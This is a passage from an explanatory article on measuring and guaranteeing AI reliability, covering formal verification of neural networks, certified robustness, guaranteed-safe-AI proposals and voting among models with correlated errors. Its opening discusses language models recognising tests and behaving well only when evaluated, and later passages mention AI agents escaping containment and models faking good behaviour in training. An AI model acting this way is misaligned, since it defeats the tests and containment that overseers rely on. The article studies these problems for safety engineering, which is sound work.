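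The last problem, which also affects honeypots, is that a language model may recognise a test. This problem has no real equivalent in the older software that the 1993 papers discussed. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then 3,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, a clean record gives no information about how it behaves in real use. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

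A model may behave better or worse when it believes it is in an exercise. One Anthropic research model, for example, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unrequested attacks in simulation could therefore be higher or lower than its rate in the same situation with real targets.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well only during tests. A tester would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in use, then estimate how often the model would act catastrophically. Because activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, it might detect a danger that no tester could trigger. This is still only an idea, and it would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could never satisfy it by accident. It would also need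 estimates for long sequences of actions at probabilities as low as those researchers have so far reached only for single words.

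## Can a neural network be proved to be safe?

Testers can only try a finite number of inputs, but a proof can cover infinitely many at once. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that a network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the claim is

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X,

where Φ is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of unsafe outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level per pixel value, and S might contain every answer except "stop sign".

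Inside X, the network never fails, however often each input turns up and however hard an attacker searches. Outside X, the certificate guarantees nothing. If the property is the right one, certificates therefore limit the failure rate as follows:

P(failure) ≤ P(the input lies outside every certified set).

To reach 10⁻⁹ failures per demand by proof alone, engineers would have to certify sets containing all but one in a billion of the inputs the system receives in use.

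### Turning a network into a constraint problem

Researchers know most about verifying networks made of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of the network's arithmetic is linear, so a verifier can write the network as a list of linear equations plus one either/or condition for each unit. It adds the limits on the input and the condition that the desired property is false, then searches for values that satisfy everything. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

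Suppose a network with two units computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. When x is zero or positive, the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, the first unit is off, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

Each case is easy because only linear equations remain, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

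Their program, Reluplex, usually avoids most of the cases. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the either/or conditions and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that unit's condition five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the limits on the remaining units often determined whether each was on or off.

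The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu's engineers had first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

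Earlier checks of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad instruction between the simulated points. Reluplex took about 11 hours of computing to prove two properties for 42 networks, both requiring that the networks never output "clear of conflict" for certain intruders directly ahead. Proving another property took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, and the engineers planned to fix this by retraining.

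These certificates cover large regions of possible encounters, which is feasible because only five numbers describe an encounter. But the properties also needed checking. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored instruction when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous instruction. None of the ten properties required the aircraft to avoid colliding. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that a drone following the instructions stays clear of other aircraft.

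### How far exact verification reaches

The best current tools use *branch and bound*. They first calculate rough limits on the output without splitting the problem into cases. In the example above, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so this step shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove that it stays below 1.5. The tool then splits the problem at x = 0 and recalculates. The limit drops to 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. On a large network, a tool may need many thousands of splits, which it can process in parallel on graphics chips.

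These tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 main sets of problems, up from 16 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 main problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Each ACAS Xu problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days.

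The 94% figure makes verification look easier than it is. Almost a third of the problems came from a single set with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple baseline tool settled 46% of all the problems. The table describes some of the organisers' problems, whether or not any tool solved them.

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
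|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | about 4,000 | 30 | The network correctly classifies every point in a box around paraphrases of a sentence, such as a user asking whether the chatbot is a robot |
| Control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A controller keeps a simulated system within safe limits, from anywhere in a bounded region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The instruction is right throughout a region of encounters |
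| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The label stays the same if the camera moves or turns very slightly, by 0.01 millimetres for example |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

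In the table, properties that matter directly for safety appear mainly where the input is a few numbers. For images, the input sets are tiny neighbourhoods around particular photographs, and a robot's camera will move by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The transformers in the table share their basic design with language models but have only two or three layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the chat models that Angell and colleagues tested, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

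Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more ordinary mistakes. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of them labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was right and stayed right under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. A similar network labels 57.2% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 35.5% under changes of up to 8/255. Across six networks, 5% of the proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

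By the inequality above, a certified accuracy of 66% means a failure rate of at most 34% per image under attack, or about half a nine. This bound applies only to attacks on images like those in the test. A new photograph comes without a correct label, so a certificate for it can show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

The tools make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The winner's error rate of one in about 3,200 corresponds to roughly three and a half nines of reliability per problem. The real error rates could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

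Some of the trouble comes from rounding. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit can end up on the wrong side of it. Katz and colleagues warned in 2017 that rounding kept Reluplex's results from being fully guaranteed. The 2026 organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples and put those that worked only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in a separate category.

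### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the constraint problem by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for this procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p_A be the probability that the network gives the leading answer to a noisy copy. If we treat all the other answers as a single class, the result can't change for any alteration of the image smaller than

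R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. (This Φ isn't the network Φ used earlier.) The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the leading answer from the others and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The image starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the boundary, and an alteration of size d moves it d/σ of them closer. The leading answer's probability drops to one half when d reaches R. The probability falls no faster for a boundary of any other shape.

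With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. That is a small distance for an image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover every change to a single pixel. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than one brightness level in 255.

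Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certificate depends on sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower limit for p_A that would be too high at most 0.1% of the time. If all n copies get the same answer, the limit is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies it is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With the same σ, a million copies would raise the cap only to about 2.2.

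So the certificate itself can be wrong, with a probability that the user chooses. At 0.1%, a car camera that takes ten images a second could get 36 invalid certificates an hour. That rate is easy to reduce. With the same 100,000 copies and an error probability of one in a billion, the cap on the radius falls only from 1.9 to about 1.8. Computing is a much bigger obstacle, because the network would have to run a million times a second.

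On ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71%, one of the strongest results since, by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. This is impressive progress on networks far larger than most in the verification competition, but 29% of images still have no certificate, even for alterations too small for people to notice.

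Smoothing also works with other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to attacks that corrupt training labels.

### What can be guaranteed for a language model?

Text creates a different problem because there are so many possible prompts and no natural way to group them. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments. Ten of them in a row can form about 10⁴⁷ different prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier may have to try every prompt if it can only run the model and can't use its internal structure.

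One possible shortcut is to limit how much any change in the input can affect the output. But the limits for successive layers multiply, so if each of 50 layers could at most double a change, the overall limit would be a factor of about 10¹⁵, which is too large to be useful. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that a strict limit would also stop the model from focusing sharply on the relevant words, which it must do to follow exact procedures.

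The existing guarantees are therefore narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 still picks the same next word when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, 20 of the 50 texts passed. Changes that small probably can't turn the text into another sentence that a user could type, so the result has little bearing on jailbreaks.

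The method also isn't a complete proof, because it relies on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers set the factor at 2 after finding that the method accepted some false claims at 1.5. With a factor of 2, they found no false claims in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But those checks used only 150 texts, and a search can miss a counterexample.

*Compact proofs* guarantee a model's average accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues developed them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small, single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. A program could find the exact accuracy by running the model on every input. For four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes about 17 million runs, but for 20 numbers it would take about 10³⁶.

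If researchers know how the model works, they can prove a minimum accuracy without running every input. For example, they might find that the model gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that got the most attention. A verifier can check each of those steps from the model's weights and calculate the minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that a more faithful explanation leads to a shorter proof and a minimum closer to the true accuracy, so the proof also tests the explanation. The main obstacle is that any explanation leaves small unexplained errors. The verifier has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible, and they compound from step to step. The models studied also lacked components that nearly all real language models have.

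*Domain certification* works for much larger models because it puts the guarantee in a filter. Cornelius Emde and colleagues introduced it in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering questions about tax. They train a small guide model, G, only on text about that subject. When the large model, L, writes an answer y to a prompt x, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to this exact answer. It releases the answer only if

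L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y),

where c is a threshold that depends on the answer's length. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system refuses. In each attempt, the probability of writing and releasing y is at most c × G(y), so over all the attempts

P(the system outputs y, given x) ≤ T × c × G(y), for every prompt x.

The guide model never receives the prompt, so nothing an attacker types can raise the right-hand side, which is an advantage over learned filters. The proof doesn't depend on the size of L, because the system needs only the probabilities that L assigns to its answers.

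The weakness is that the guarantee applies to one exact text. Suppose G gives a particular poison recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, c is 10²⁰ and T is 5. Then no prompt can produce that recipe, word for word, with a probability above 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. But a recipe can be worded in countless ways. If G would write some poison recipe once in a billion answers, the limit for all such recipes of that length together is 5 × 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10¹¹. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this limit guarantees nothing.

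A smaller c would help, but it would also block good answers. G doesn't take the user's question as input, so it assigns a tiny probability to almost any specific answer, while L may assign the same answer a fairly high one. The method also depends on a narrow subject, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All the certificates so far concern a network's outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their co-authors include Christian Szegedy, whose team discovered adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. The proposal has three parts:

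- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model might describe the power stations, the cables and the range of possible demand. The specification might limit the yearly probability of a blackout to one in a million. The AI could then be as large and opaque as its makers liked, provided each plan passed the verifier before it took effect.

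A guarantee of this kind is a failure rate with a condition attached. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε when the world model and the specification are right, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters).

If the second term is 1%, it makes no practical difference whether ε is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². Supporters and critics mostly disagree about how small the second term can get.

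Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the gap between a formal model and the real world can't be made small enough for most of the dangers people worry about. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees from them. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed these limitations, which engineers have understood for decades. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic estimated that some of the proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that an adequate model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

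Writing the specification may be even harder. People can define a blackout, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "harm to people" that covers manipulation, slow poisoning and the loss of political control. The ACAS Xu engineers had trouble even with a property involving only five numbers. This *specification gap* is the difference between what the mathematics requires and what people want.

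One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be complete if its assumptions are cautious. A bridge designer can assume a heavier load than any that will occur, instead of predicting every lorry. This works for the grid, where engineers know the largest plausible demand, but much less well for a new molecule in a human body, because nobody knows the worst case.

Supporters also expect AI to do most of the modelling and proving, so they consider the rarity of formal proofs today weak evidence about what will be possible. That seems right for proofs, because a computer can check them. A computer can't check a world model in the same way, because the model has to match the world rather than a set of axioms. An AI could write a detailed model of an epidemic in an afternoon, but people would still need data and time to find out whether it was accurate.

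In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposed a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban drugs that lack them. But the evidence for a drug's safety comes from trials on patients, not from a proof based on a model of the body, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than it supports requiring proofs.

### A programme changes course

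The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When Dalrymple launched it in 2024, he hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that a "gatekeeper" should check powerful AI's outputs before they are used.

The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page attributes a later change to companies making dangerous, dual-use AI openly available, which the plan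 had assumed might not happen. A gatekeeper can't protect against the misuse of these models because people can run them without it.

Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

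Ammann still has hope for systems that contain neural networks. One hope is the *neural certificate*, a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check. For a controller that has to bring a drone to a hover, the function might measure how far the drone is from hovering. A second network learns the function, and a verifier then confirms that its value shrinks at every step, everywhere in a given region. The control tasks in the verification competition are of this type, and their networks have only a few thousand parameters.

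She also accepts part of the critics' case. She writes that as computers take over the proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. Her plan includes monitors that compare what happens in operation with what the world model allows.

### Proving the program instead of the AI

The programme's new focus mostly avoids having to prove anything about a large network. An AI writes a conventional program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A small, trusted piece of software called a *proof checker* then verifies every step and rejects the proof if it has a gap.

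This greatly reduces how reliable the AI has to be. A model that writes a valid proof only once in a hundred attempts wastes computing time, but its failures do no harm if the checker works. Even an AI that was trying to deceive its users couldn't get a false proof past a correct checker. Tests are much easier to cheat, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The checker must still be very reliable, but unlike a network with billions of parameters, it is small enough for experts to examine closely.

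Verified software has a good but short record. In HACMS, an American military research programme, engineers used seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, in several vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood sustained attack by professional hackers. The work was slow and expensive because people wrote the proofs, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can remove this limit.

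AI is already useful for building verifiers. Over two months, Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's coding assistant to create a verifier called vibecheck, which they entered in the 2026 competition. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Nobody has proved vibecheck itself correct, though. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate checker can verify, and it would then matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

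One aim of ARIA's projects is to contain AI agents with verified software. This might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped through a software vulnerability. A proof could rule out whole classes of such vulnerabilities, but not a misunderstanding between people, like the one behind Anthropic's three break-ins.

The specification gap remains, but for software it is often narrower. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification is complete once it also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Security properties such as "no program can read another program's memory" are harder to write down, but experts can do it.

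In a few cases, people may be able to replace a network with a program of this kind. Tegmark described what he called a toy example, a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as ordinary Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Nobody has a comparable program for recognising a pedestrian or deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous, and people use neural networks for such tasks because they don't know how to write one.

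Hatfield-Dodds therefore welcomes AI-written, verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that a society using AI only to write verified tools would lose out to those who used general-purpose AI directly. An agent that negotiates a contract or runs a laboratory also makes decisions that no existing specification covers, even if every program it uses is provably correct.

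## Can a reliable system be built from unreliable models?

AI developers can try to build a very reliable system from much less reliable parts, as airliner manufacturers do. They can run several models and take a vote, put filters one behind another, or let a simple program overrule a learned one. How much this helps depends mostly on how often the parts fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

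Suppose a developer checks a model's answers with three filters, and each filter misses 1% of the dangerous ones. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a layered defence of this general kind.) A dangerous answer gets out only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of that is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a language that was rare in all of their training data. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The shared cause alone lets through 0.1 × 0.01, or one dangerous answer in a thousand. That is about a thousand times as many as the first calculation suggested, and adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

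Voting works in a similar way. If each model is wrong with probability p, and the wrong models all give the same answer, a vote among three fails when at least two are wrong:

P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 1%, that is about 3 in 10,000. The table compares the case where all errors are independent with the case where a tenth of them share a common cause.

| Arrangement, each part failing 1% of the time | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
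|---|---|---|
| One part | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Majority of three | 3 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Majority of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority of eleven | 0.4 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three filters, any of which can block | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

On paper, eleven mediocre models are enough for nine nines per decision. In the last column, nothing gets past three nines.

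A developer therefore has to know how many errors the filters share, which is as hard to measure as a very low failure rate. To claim a failure rate of one in a million for the three filters, the developer must show that at most one in 10,000 of one filter's misses also gets past the other two. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 misses by that filter, each caught by at least one of the others. At a miss rate of 1%, collecting them takes three million dangerous answers, as many as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the target failure rate is extremely low.

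### Programs that fail together

Engineers can reasonably assume that parts wear out independently, although a shared cause can still make them fail together. In one aircraft crash, a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers have less reason to expect design flaws to be independent. They have tested whether they are with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the final output is the answer that most versions give.

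In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

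Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Programs from the two universities also shared faults with each other, so hiring programmers with different teachers wouldn't have removed them.

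Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on 702 inputs. Based on the published counts of joint failures, at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together on about 37 inputs, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the number would have been about one.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In their fairly modest original conclusion, they wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version systems could still be useful if engineers allowed for shared errors.

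Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Pairing 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. Having the programs vote in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

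Those totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a fault that makes them fail together on some 420 inputs. A trio would then fail on all of those inputs if it included two or more of the 18 programs, and on none of them otherwise. If trios were chosen at random, 69% would include at most one of the 18, and 68% of the real trios had no failures. If this is what happened, a developer who picked one trio couldn't tell whether voting would correct the fault without a test that happened to trigger it.

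Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought the specification was clear and blamed the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis. Both studies used the same specification, so they disagree about the cause. Either cause would affect programmers even if they never communicated. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs, but any two fail together on 0.5%, which is 50 times the rate that independence predicts.

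### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. Using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had been random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, the most accurate models, which developers would most like to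 combine, will also be the least independent.

This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so it can't be used in the voting formula. Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain some of the agreement, because two good models would both choose the right answer and both be marked wrong. Still, the agreement matters because models that make the same error can outvote a model that is right.

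Shared errors weaken voting on real questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote among all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time. Weak members alone wouldn't explain this, because 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by voting. But on questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

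A simple formula, which *Odds Law* (2026) includes, gives the number of independent voters that a panel is worth. For n voters whose errors have correlation ρ,

effective voters = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models judging other models' answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did no better than its best member. By the formula, the correlation between the judges was about 0.39, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

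Developers can also ask one model the same question many times and use its most common answer. This removes errors that come from random word choice but not errors that the model usually makes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) puts the limit on accuracy at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. If that answer is wrong on 2% of questions, the failure rate stays near 2% even with a million votes.

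### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Many developers hope to make up for imperfect alignment techniques by combining several, a strategy called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions, comparing seven techniques with seven *failure modes*, such as a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

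Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models because they all train on feedback, whether from people, from an AI that follows written principles, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In Dung and Mai's table, these three share five of the seven failure modes, so using all three adds much less protection than three techniques that fail independently would.

Other combinations look better, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty. The only failure mode the table marks for both is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness.

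These are two researchers' judgments, and they call their analysis exploratory. For one technique, they rule out deception and collusion between AIs in the table but treat both as possible in the text. A list of shared weaknesses also can't give a failure rate, because a single shared weakness might cause almost no failures or nearly all of them. The paper is more useful for choosing which techniques to combine than for estimating how safe the combination is.

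### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of redundancy comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to complete all of them without a mistake.

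The model made an error in roughly one step in a thousand, so a single attempt would have gone wrong about a thousand times. The team's system, MAKER, prevents this in three ways:

- It gives each move to a fresh copy of the model, which receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The copy returns its move and the new position, which go to the next copy.
- It samples several replies for each move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
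- It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than about 750 word fragments, because these are signs of a confused model.

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that the wrong replies all agree with each other, and that an answer needs a lead of k votes. If the replies are independent, the vote picks the right answer with probability

P(right) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate is about 10⁻⁹ per step, and the chance of a flawless run is 99.9%. With k = 2, that chance falls to about a third.

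The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. For s steps at a price of c per reply, it is about c × s × k/(2p − 1), where the necessary lead k grows with the logarithm of s. The run needed a little over three million replies, or about three per step. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their cheap model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered, some of which made fewer errors.

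The errors weren't fully independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the team kept long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were also both wrong considerably more often than expected by chance. Discarding those replies removed many of these double errors. By the rule of three, a million steps without an error support a claim of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶ errors per step, or five and a half nines. That is an excellent result for a model with three nines, but the figure of 10⁻⁹ still depends on the assumption of independence.

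The puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so each step had exactly one right answer, and a program could compare replies character by character. The positions of the 20 disks gave each copy all the information it needed. If the strategy had been wrong, every copy would have followed it, and the vote would have been unanimous even when the move was wrong.

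Larger steps quickly make voting impractical. If one move in a thousand is wrong, two one-move replies usually match, but two 10,000-move replies almost never do. By the team's formulas, steps that large would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive. For tasks like designing a drug trial, nobody has a list of tiny steps with one right answer each, and writing the list would be most of the work. In the team's early experiments, models broke a task down themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether any important problems can't be split this way.

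### The Six Sigma Agent

Some companies already claim that voting works for ordinary office tasks. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Lyzr that splits work such as checking invoices into small actions and has several models vote on each. They claim the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, using models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

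That number appears to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. The formula gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 voters, while 3.4 per million was the target limit. Demonstrating 3.4 per million by testing would take almost 900,000 correctly checked actions with no errors.

The system also doesn't always use 13 votes, because it starts with five and collects more only if the largest group of matching answers has less than 60% of the votes. Three matching wrong answers out of five are exactly 60%, so the system would accept them. If wrong answers match, as the formula assumes, this rule alone allows about 1,200 errors per million.

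Shared errors make the claim even less plausible. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies, and they give their own formula for correlated errors:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(failure if independent) + ρ × p.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is over a thousand times the advertised rate. The paper solves the formula incorrectly and so concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The correct limit for 13 voters is about 0.00005.

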